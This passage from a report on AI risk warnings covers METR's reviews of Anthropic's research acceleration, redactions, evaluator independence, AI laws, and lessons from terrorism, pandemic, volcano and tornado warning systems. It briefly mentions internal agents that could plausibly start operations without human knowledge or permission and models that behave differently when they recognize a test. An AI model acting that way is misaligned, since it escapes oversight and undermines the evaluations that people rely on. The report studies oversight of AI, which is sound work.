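| METR's threshold review | Models of 15 July | Whether Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold | Plausible |
| METR's acceleration assessment | October | Pace of progress compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times |

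The automation index rates work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction under human oversight. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the share of work at this level rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and no measured area had reached AL5.

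The index doesn't show how much AI speeds up research. Suppose its percentages represent shares of working time. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, research would become about 1.35 times as fast. If AI also made another 64% of the work 1.5 times as fast, research would become about 1.9 times as fast.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which it acknowledges is risky. A model might overrate work that resembles its own, and an outsider without the underlying records cannot tell whether it has. METR or another evaluator could test the index by rating a random sample of tasks by hand and publishing how often its ratings matched Claude's.

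The September system card is also compatible with METR's assessment. METR found that the overall pace had roughly doubled by October and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase. To contradict the system card, METR would have had to show that AI caused a doubling and that the doubling lasted. According to thezvi, the system card itself estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which does not rule out 2.

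### Where METR and Anthropic disagree

The clearest disagreement is about the models Anthropic had on 15 July. The company has an early warning threshold for automated research, which Rodriguez describes as the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. By the time it reaches that threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Whether it has crossed the threshold affects how soon those protections are due.

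In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had made its research much faster but had not crossed the threshold of doubling its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

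Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the estimate had a typical error of 0.3 in either direction, there would be a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which is a fair reason to put the chance below 46%, but not to leave the possibility out of the public version. METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

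METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but disagreed about the threshold, which it thought those models had plausibly crossed. Risk can be low even when a model has crossed an early warning threshold, because the threshold is meant to prompt protections before the danger is high. An early warning should also come when a crossing is merely plausible, as OpenAI's did in August when it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. By that standard, METR's position is stronger than Anthropic's.

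METR's October estimate can't settle the question about July, because it covers later models and compares Anthropic's progress with an earlier period instead of with what the company could have done without AI. Suppose METR is right that progress had doubled and that AI accounted for 80% of the increase. Without AI, other changes would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the earlier rate, so AI sped up progress by a factor of 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80%, the total pace would have to be about 2.7 times the earlier rate for AI alone to have doubled it, which is within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. AI's true effect is probably somewhat larger than this calculation suggests, because Anthropic already used some AI in the earlier period.

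Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, was more definite. After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Her disagreement with the official review shows how much still depends on interpretation, even within one organization.

Anthropic did not dispute METR's main findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He also promised a separate Anthropic analysis explaining where the company stood relative to its own policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

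METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models, and METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. That possibility looks much more likely after the October assessment, in which staff described AI mainly as an assistant.

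### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

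Anthropic justifies the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers go faster. McCandlish argued that explaining publicly what was driving the speed-up would disclose commercially sensitive information and worsen the risk METR was worried about. This is a better argument for secrecy than most companies have. If a new training method had doubled the pace at Anthropic, publishing it might soon do the same at several other companies.

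But the same argument can justify hiding almost anything. A detail that would help a rival may be the one an independent expert needs to find a mistake in METR's reasoning. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had commercial reasons to keep its methods secret whether or not it was worried about safety.

Redactions do less damage when the evaluator has the right to describe them. Anthropic could remove information but not METR's conclusions, so readers saw the warning but not most of the evidence for it. If Anthropic could have removed the conclusions too, readers might have seen no warning. According to KSL, the redactions also limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration, so some of the uncertainty in the public version may come from the redactions rather than the data.

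Readers can't tell whether the redacted evidence would make METR's case for acceleration more or less convincing. thezvi thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than the public one. That is plausible, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several reasonable interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

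Voluntary reports raise a similar problem even without visible redactions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August risk report, thezvi praised Anthropic for voluntarily disclosing alarming facts, but only on the assumption that it had not silently left out the worst ones. METR, which had access to the private version, could check that assumption only for the report's section on automated research. It found the public version too reassuring, although it judged the underlying risk to be low.

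### The terms that evaluators accept

METR's rights have varied a good deal from one project to the next, even within 2026.

| Published | Subject | What METR could use | What companies could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Agents inside four companies | Internal models and non-public information | Leave silently or redact, but not block the report |
| October | Misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report | The internal risk report only | Redact or veto the review |
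| November | Acceleration at Anthropic | Eleven weeks of data and interviews | Redact non-public information |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could include in the public report. The public report concluded that agents could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

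The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor changes in response. But until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave the project without outsiders knowing. If a fifth company had taken part and left after a bad result, the published report could look the same. The finding is therefore good evidence about the four companies METR named, but weaker evidence about the industry as a whole.

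METR also mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not tell readers which. It admitted that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected the project's design and smaller decisions. It did not object to every redaction, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant.

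It still stood by its conclusions. Leaving out a poorly supported claim is normal editing and would not be worrying on its own, but an evaluator who needs to be invited back may demand stronger evidence for criticism than for praise, perhaps without realizing it. The lack of comparisons also makes the report less useful to anyone who wants to know which company's safeguards are weakest.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less freedom in the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have stopped them from publishing. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions in response to its comments. But readers would never have seen a review that Anthropic vetoed, so the reviews published under such terms may be more favourable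 than the full set that evaluators write.

Anthropic has since promised to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with continuing access instead of visiting for a single study. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the promise in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI pledged to match it. METR's 2026 studies were separate from this scheme. Jurkovic and colleagues had less access than Anthropic later described for embedded evaluators, and they expect different terms in future. Continuing access would make it harder for a company to prepare for an inspection, but an evaluator who spends a year among the same colleagues may find it harder to criticize them.

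### Who pays the checker

Evidence from other industries suggests that auditors become much less honest when the companies they inspect choose and pay them. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants hired their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomized trial with 473 plants there.

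Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, which are tiny particles of soot and dust. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Auditors often reported readings just below the limit. Even if every violation they reported was real, 52 of every 93 clean reports were false. A clean report gave the regulator almost no information, because it raised the chance that a plant was obeying the rule from 41% to at most 44%.

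For the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other teams recheck some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on a false report.

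The trial tested the changes together, so it does not show how much difference central payment would make without the rechecks. The lesson also applies only partly to AI. A second team can check a chimney reading by measuring the same chimney again, but a second evaluator could reasonably interpret METR's evidence differently.

Credit ratings depend more on judgement, so they are probably a closer comparison. Rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. They originally sold their ratings to investors, but in the 1970s they began charging the borrowers, Moody's first and Standard & Poor's in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that while only Moody's charged borrowers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After Standard & Poor's also began charging borrowers, its ratings rose and the difference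 disappeared.

The consequences were much worse in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid for the ratings and could switch agencies if they disliked the result. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that received Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The ratings also failed because the agencies' models badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once. But an agency that corrected its models before its rivals did would have lost customers.

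METR avoids the most obvious form of this conflict. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* and METR's *Featured Research*. Companies do give it free use of their models, and METR says it used the tokens from Anthropic mostly for data analysis. The tokens have some value, but access to the models is worth far more to an organization that exists to study frontier models.

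A company can therefore pressure METR, even without paying it, by inviting a more lenient evaluator next time. There is no sign that Anthropic has done so. METR criticized Anthropic's February risk report in May, got much deeper access in August, and then published findings that were awkward for a company about to list its shares. This is encouraging, but it covers only one company over one year, and others may be less tolerant.

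### What the law lets outsiders see

No law required Anthropic to give METR access. The laws now in force or about to take effect mostly require developers to disclose more about their own tests. These disclosures help outsiders find contradictions but do not give them the underlying data.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. The act does not require an independent audit, and a developer could comply by reporting that no outside evaluators took part.

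SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. METR studied this kind of risk at the four companies, but the summaries are not public. Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Anthropic's explanation for redacting METR's report would probably fit these exemptions. The act also protects employees who report serious dangers, and they may be better placed than any evaluator to know what a company has left out.

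New York's amended act closely follows California's model and, like Illinois's, takes effect in January 2027. It adds an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers and publish annual reports. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, as in the Illinois bill. Quick reports help officials respond, but they arrive only after something has gone wrong, and they do not show the public whether a danger level was correct beforehand.

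The European Union gives officials the strongest powers to check what developers report. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to fine developers, demand information and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Unlike the participants in METR's four-company project, a developer can't withdraw to avoid an expert it doesn't want.

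The EU also has a code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they are complying with the act. Signatories promise to use independent outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. They send detailed reports to the AI Office but only have to publish summaries, and only when these help to assess or reduce the risks. European officials may therefore know far more about a model than the public does. If the AI Office published its own conclusion for each model, outsiders would at least know whether somebody with full access agreed with the developer.

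In the United States, the federal government has mostly encouraged companies to police themselves. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it could not legally stop a company from dismissing its auditor after an unwelcome finding.

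## What have warning levels for other hazards achieved?

Even an honestly set warning level is useful only if people act on it. Governments and scientists have used warning levels for terrorism, pandemics, volcanoes and tornadoes, with very different results. The American terrorism alert was widely mocked. Tornado warnings save lives, even though about three in four are false alarms.

### Five colours for terrorism

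In March 2002, six months after the 11 September attacks, the US government introduced a scale of five threat levels: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). Senior federal officials chose the level after reviewing intelligence about possible attacks. Shapiro and Cohen point out in *Color Bind* (2007) that the presidential directive behind the scale never explained what made a risk "high" or "severe". An earlier federal plan, from January 2001, had described in detail what kinds of intelligence would trigger each of its own levels.

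The new scale also came without instructions. Its designers gave agencies and local officials a year to decide what they would do at each level, but the agencies and officials had more urgent work and never wrote the plans. In national exercises in 2003 and 2005, officials were still unsure what to do at red. The government also gave the public mixed messages when it raised the level over the 2003 holiday season but told people to travel and do business as usual.

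Between 2002 and mid-2007, the national level never dropped below yellow, and it rose to orange eight times. None of the eight alerts ended because authorities had broken up a terrorist cell. Associated Press (2009) reported that the level had not changed since 2006. A page that the Department of Homeland Security published in November 2010 still showed yellow for the country and orange for airlines.

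The level probably stayed high because officials had no good reason to lower it. They would have been blamed for choosing green a week before an attack, but not for staying at yellow through another quiet month. The system also had no criteria for green that could have forced a decision. In February 2003, the administration lowered the level from orange to yellow, partly so that it could raise the level again when the Iraq war began without reaching red. The colour then reflected officials' wish to keep room on the scale as well as the danger they saw.

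In 2003 polls about the US color-coded terrorism alert system, 73% of Americans could name the current level and 57% thought the system gave useful information, but only 9% had changed their daily routine because of it. By August 2004, 40% believed that increases in the level were at least partly political. President Bush's approval rating rose by about 3% on average after an increase, which shows that he could benefit from alerts but not that he ordered them for that reason. Local officials also lost interest. Police in Phoenix worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert but not during later ones.

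Shapiro and Cohen use probability to explain why a national alert gives people little reason to act. The chance that a particular target will be hit is roughly the chance of an attack, given the alert, divided by the number of possible targets. If an alert means a 20% chance of an attack and there are 10,000 possible targets, each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being hit. If the alert names five buildings, each has a 4% chance. The department's warnings did become more specific. According to the Transparency Policy Project, one in August 2004 named the Prudential building in Newark and the headquarters of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. However, a specific warning can expose intelligence sources, and terrorists can respond by attacking somewhere else.

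Trust in terrorism alerts also tends to fall over time, even if the alerts are good. When no attack follows, the public cannot tell whether extra security deterred the attackers or there were never any attackers. A claim of success from officials would not help, because they would make it in either case.

France had a colour scale too, but each level triggered specific security measures, such as more gendarmes at railway stations. The US federal government could not easily copy this, because it had no power to order states and private companies to act. It had to persuade them, so it depended much more on their trust.

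In 2009, a government task force split over whether to abolish the colour-coded US terrorism alerts. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel to Homeland Security* reports that all members agreed the system needed reform if it was to stay. In their report, reproduced by Security Debrief, they asked for criteria for changing the alert level, a procedure for applying those criteria, and dedicated staff, which the system lacked in a crisis.

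A new system replaced the colours in 2011. City of Miramar's *DHS Discontinues Color-Coded Alert System* repeats the department's promise to issue an alert only when there was a credible threat, and to tell people how to stay safe. Each alert had an expiry date. But *The Problem of Warning* (Grossman, 2015) found that the new system had issued no alerts since it began. There may have been no credible threat in those four years, or the threshold may have been too high, and the public had no way to tell which.

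### Pandemic phases that measured spread

The World Health Organization (WHO) had a clearer scale when a new H1N1 influenza virus, often called swine flu, appeared in 2009. The scale had six phases, and the higher ones depended on how widely the virus was spreading between people. WHO's head, Margaret Chan, chose the phase on the advice of an emergency committee of experts. *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), an outside review published by WHO, describes how this worked.

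Chan raised the phase from 3 to 4 on 27 April and to 5 two days later, after the virus had spread from person to person in two countries in the same region. By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 confirmed cases. On 11 June, with the virus established in more than one region, she declared phase 6, a pandemic.

Phase 6 did not mean that the disease had become more severe. A senior WHO official, Keiji Fukuda, told journalists so before the declaration, and Chan said that most patients had mild symptoms. But many people assume that the top of a warning scale means the greatest danger, and a page on WHO's website had encouraged this assumption by describing pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness".

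WHO then changed the description without notice or explanation. IP-Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination in WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010) reports that WHO was accused of removing severity from its guidelines and denied it. The reviewers accepted that the official definition depended only on spread, but thought WHO's silence had made an attempt at consistency look like a secret change.

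Adding severity to the scale might not have prevented the confusion, because early estimates of severity were poor. Among 899 patients in Mexican hospitals, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of them died. These alarming figures left out everyone who recovered at home. In August 2009, advisers to the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, about five times the later estimates. The reviewers recommended measuring severity separately, stating the uncertainty, and practising these assessments on ordinary influenza every year.

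Financial interests made the phases harder to trust. Some vaccine contracts took effect at phase 6, so critics suspected that the drug industry had influenced the decision to declare it. WHO had kept the names of its emergency committee secret to protect members from outside pressure. When it published them in August 2010, it also disclosed that five members and an adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest. The reviewers found no evidence of commercial influence and concluded that WHO had waited to declare phase 6 until the spread was undeniable, but by then the secrecy had damaged trust in the committee more than it had protected its members.

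The phases worked best where WHO had prepared a response. Immediately after declaring phase 5, WHO began sending about three million courses of antiviral drugs from a stockpile to 72 countries, and delivered them within a month. Nobody had made similar arrangements for vaccines. The first doses took five months to produce, and many populations had little or no access to them throughout the pandemic. Several governments also ignored WHO's non-binding advice against trade restrictions and banned pork imports. One country ordered a cull of all its pigs.

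The trouble arose partly because officials had spent years preparing for a different virus, H5N1 bird flu. It killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person, so planners expected a deadly disease that they might contain at its source. H1N1 was much milder and reached several countries within days.

The reviewers criticized WHO's pandemic scale for having more phases than distinct responses, and suggested three phases. In 2013, WHO adopted four and advised countries to act on their own assessment of local risk rather than on the global phase.

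### Volcano alert levels

Volcano observatories have more direct evidence. Their instruments detect small earthquakes, swelling ground and changes in escaping gas, all of which can mean that magma is rising. But magma often stalls underground, so these readings are not always followed by an eruption. Scientists therefore compare them with the volcano's history and decide on a warning level together.

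The US Geological Survey issues volcano alerts for people on the ground at four levels, from "normal" to "warning". It uses a separate colour code for aircraft because an ash cloud can endanger a jet far from the volcano without threatening anyone below. WHO could have avoided some of its trouble during the 2009 flu pandemic by rating spread and severity separately.

The best-known success is the five-level warning scale for Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, which Philippine and American scientists wrote a few weeks before the volcano's 1991 eruption. Level 3 meant that an eruption was possible within two weeks, and level 4 that one was possible within 24 hours. Officials evacuated people from a wider area as the danger grew. The scientists also set waiting periods before they could lower the level, in case a quiet spell came just before a larger eruption. The two countries' agencies estimate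 that their forecasts saved at least 5,000 lives. They were assessing their own work, but the estimate is plausible because tens of thousands of people had left the area before the largest eruption.

Economic pressure can affect both the warning level and how people respond to it. In 1982, the US Geological Survey issued its lowest category of warning for the area around Mammoth Lakes, a ski resort in California. No eruption followed, and residents blamed the agency for lost tourism and falling house prices. Before Nevado del Ruiz erupted in Colombia in 1985, scientists had mapped the danger to the town of Armero, but officials were reluctant to pay for an evacuation that might prove unnecessary. Mudflows from the volcano killed about 23,000 people.

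An accurate warning level is also of little use if nobody has to act on it. In November 2019, New Zealand's monitoring agency raised Whakaari, a volcanic island popular with tourists, to level 2, the highest level short of an eruption. The agency didn't decide who could visit, and tour companies kept taking people there. The volcano erupted three weeks later with 47 people on the island, and 22 of them died.

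Attaching an action to a level would have helped at Whakaari, but it also puts more pressure on whoever sets the level. If level 2 automatically closed the island, every increase to that level would cost the tour companies money, and they would have a strong reason to dispute it.

### Tornado warnings and the boy who cried wolf

In the United States, local offices of the National Weather Service issue tornado warnings based on radar, weather conditions, reports from observers and the forecaster's judgement. A warning covers a stated area and ends automatically after a stated period unless forecasters issue another one. It means that most people there should take shelter at once.

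Forecasters can also check their results by counting hits (a warning and a tornado), false alarms (a warning but no tornado) and misses (a tornado but no warning). The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that are false alarms. It averages 75% for American tornado warnings, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019).

Warnings can save lives despite this ratio. After the weather service installed a national network of Doppler radar, the share of tornadoes with a warning rose from 35% to 60%, and expected deaths per tornado were 45% lower. Deaths fell most when people had 10 to 15 minutes' notice. Longer notice helped less, possibly because people who wait longer conclude that no tornado is coming.

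Forecasters have long worried that too many false alarms will teach people to ignore warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested this with records of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, comparing areas with different false-alarm ratios and adjusting for other influences on casualties. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher.

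Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people directly whether they had taken shelter, which the earlier study did not observe. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, they interviewed 804 people by telephone after 17 weather events, generally within a few weeks. Where a county's official false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower. If 70% of people would otherwise have acted, this would reduce the share to about 66%.

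The same survey casts doubt on the usual explanation that people ignore warnings because they have noticed many false ones. If that were true, people who think false alarms are common should take less action, but Trainor and colleagues found that they did not. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2 out of 10, even though the official false-alarm ratio was above 50% in most areas. Trust in local weather forecasters predicted people's impressions of how common false alarms were better than the official ratio did.

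People may respond to false alarms without keeping count of them, but other differences between the places may also explain the result. The 804 respondents came from only 17 places, so the comparison between false-alarm ratios has far fewer independent cases than the number of respondents suggests. Only 11% of the households sampled took part, and the respondents were older than the local population. Trainor and colleagues themselves urge caution in interpreting their findings.

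Other research is also mixed. According to their review, much of the earlier work on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found that false alarms had no effect on how people responded. A more recent study linked false alarms and misses to lower trust in the weather service, and lower trust to less willingness to act, but it asked about hypothetical warnings. None of these studies randomly assigned towns to receive false alarms, which would be unethical. The evidence for a cry-wolf effect is therefore suggestive, and the casualty records are the strongest part of it, but the effect's size and cause remain uncertain.

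Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but then they miss more tornadoes. Suppose 40 tornadoes occur and forecasters issue 100 warnings, 25 of them correct. If they wait for stronger evidence, they might issue 60 warnings, 20 of them correct. The false-alarm ratio falls from 75% to 67%, but the number of tornadoes without a warning rises from 15 to 20.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters have reduced false alarms at the expense of missing more storms and giving less warning, and that Simmons sees merit in this. But his 2009 study with Sutter found that false alarms and warning times had effects of similar size on casualties, which suggests that the weather service would need better forecasts to save lives, and could not do so just by trading one kind of error for the other.

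### What the better systems have in common

| System | Action attached | Public record of hits and false alarms | Who decides | How the warning ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US terrorism colours | Almost none | No | Senior federal officials | At officials' discretion |
| WHO phases, 2009 | Some, such as sending drugs | No | WHO's head, advised by experts | On the committee's advice |
| Pinatubo levels, 1991 | Evacuation | Too few eruptions | Scientists | After a waiting period |
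| US tornado warnings | Take shelter | Yes | Local forecasters | At a stated time |

The two systems with the best results call for a clear action, have a rule for ending the warning, and rely on specialists who gain little by exaggerating the danger. Four systems are too few to show which feature matters most. Tornadoes and volcanoes are also easier to warn about, because people can often see the danger for themselves.

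The case for attaching an action to each warning level is the strongest, because the evidence comes from comparisons within warning systems as well as between them. WHO delivered antivirals quickly but vaccines slowly, largely because of differences in preparation. In August 2006, after British police broke up a plot to blow up airliners, the US government raised its warning level to red for the first time, for flights from Britain. American newspapers paid little attention to the colour and wrote mostly about the plot and the new hand-luggage rules, which set out what passengers had to do.

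As with OpenAI's precautionary levels, the number of tolerable false alarms depends on how disruptive the response is. Sheltering in a basement for half an hour is worthwhile even if three in four warnings are false. Evacuating a city for months might not be, and neither might halting a company's main AI project. A danger level that leads only to closer monitoring can therefore go off much more often than one that stops development.

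### Where the comparison with AI fails

Tornadoes are frequent enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes. No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can measure the false-alarm ratio of warnings about one. Suppose developers declare ten models dangerous and no catastrophe follows. If each model had carried a 26% chance of catastrophe, there would still be a 5% chance of getting through all ten safely. Nobody could therefore tell from ten quiet outcomes whether the warnings were useless or extremely serious. If developers add protections after each warning, a quiet outcome is even less informative, as with terrorism warnings.

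Smaller AI incidents, such as agents breaking into companies' systems, happen often enough to provide some record, so evaluators could check whether models with higher danger levels cause more of them. But small incidents may have different causes from a catastrophe, so levels that predict them would not necessarily predict a catastrophe. Even for influenza, where the data are far better, the WHO reviewers warned that the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 were too few to show that pandemics were becoming milder.

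Terrorists can also change targets after an alert, and an AI model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, whereas storms don't react to forecasts. A method that worked on past models could therefore fail on a new one. Unlike weather forecasters, AI developers have some control over the hazard, since they can change or withdraw a dangerous model. But they also have a financial interest in the model that forecasters don't have in a storm.

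A tornado warning can end when the storm passes, but an AI warning level based only on ability will tend to rise and stay high, like the indicators that track the best model so far. The terrorism scale spent years at yellow and orange, and people stopped paying attention. An AI level could come down if it also considered safeguards, but only if its publisher had decided in advance how much evidence of better protection would be enough to lower it.

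## How have the public, investors and governments responded to AI warnings?

So far, warnings about AI seem to have raised concern more than they have changed what people do. In a September 2026 poll, most Americans said there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But customers kept buying the models, investors kept buying shares in the companies, and the US government relied mainly on voluntary promises. Americans grew tired of colour-coded terrorism alerts, but AI danger levels are too new for that to have happened.

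The main warnings came within a few months of one another and of the Hugging Face break-in, so it is difficult to say which warning caused which response. In experiments, researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random who sees a warning.

### Experiments on warning messages

The largest experiments are three online studies that Hoes and Gilardi ran in 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The studies had 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Each participant in a treatment group read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines.

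The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. That is about the same as one person in four raising their rating by a point and everyone else leaving theirs unchanged. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

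Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, and found no consistent sign that it does. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of significance after correction, but this drop did not recur in the third study. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the distraction could still happen in institutions, for example in how they allocate funding or what regulators work on.

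A separate experiment with 1,200 Americans compared fearful and hopeful messages about AI catastrophe. Fearful messages raised perceived risk the most, but hopeful ones increased support for regulation more, partly because they persuaded people that regulation could work. A warning may therefore need to convince people both that they are in danger and that something can be done about it.

Campaigners have tested which messages people find most compelling. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes, four at a time, and asked them to choose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last overall. The paper's summary calls it the weakest theme across all demographics, although it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The method only ranks messages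 against one another, so it doesn't show whether any of them would persuade people to act, for example by signing a petition.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that focus groups of conservatives and liberals, held in July and August, both responded well to an account that began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are small, and these had no control group, but the result suggests that a recent incident can make a distant danger easier to take seriously.

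Prior knowledge may matter too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it, while among self-described experts 20% lowered it and nobody raised it. The audience had chosen to come, and there was no comparison group, so these figures are weak evidence about the general public.

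These studies leave out much of what matters for a public indicator. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across their studies, but not trust in whoever issues a warning. Their participants also read only one set of headlines, once. The studies therefore can't show whether people worry more when a model's level rises from High to Critical or a clock moves two minutes closer to midnight, or how soon they would stop listening after repeated alarms with no catastrophe. The closest evidence on these questions still comes from research on tornado warnings.

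### Who reacted to Astra's Critical level?

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, after the model had broken into well-protected software in tests, and released it two days later. OpenAI says its growth then accelerated, so the warning does not seem to have put customers off. They may still have believed it, since a company that wants help with spreadsheets has little reason to avoid a model that is good at hacking.

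The warning mattered most to people who defend computer systems. They had nearly four weeks between OpenAI's first statement about the Critical level, on 7 August, and the model's release on 3 September. If they believed the statement, they should have fixed known flaws faster. Nobody seems to have published figures on whether they did, so the warning's main practical benefit is unknown.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 3 September, two days after OpenAI declared Astra Critical. The bill would permanently ban AI that could exceed human cognitive abilities and pause advanced AI development until a new agency had set up safeguards. Two days is very little time to draft a bill, so it may not have been a response to the Critical level, despite the timing. An opinion article in Common Dreams that describes the bill traces the growing alarm to the Hugging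 Face attack in July and to a researcher's resignation a week after the Astra announcement.

### The September warnings

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote on X that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Common Dreams, the post had 153 million views within 36 hours. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

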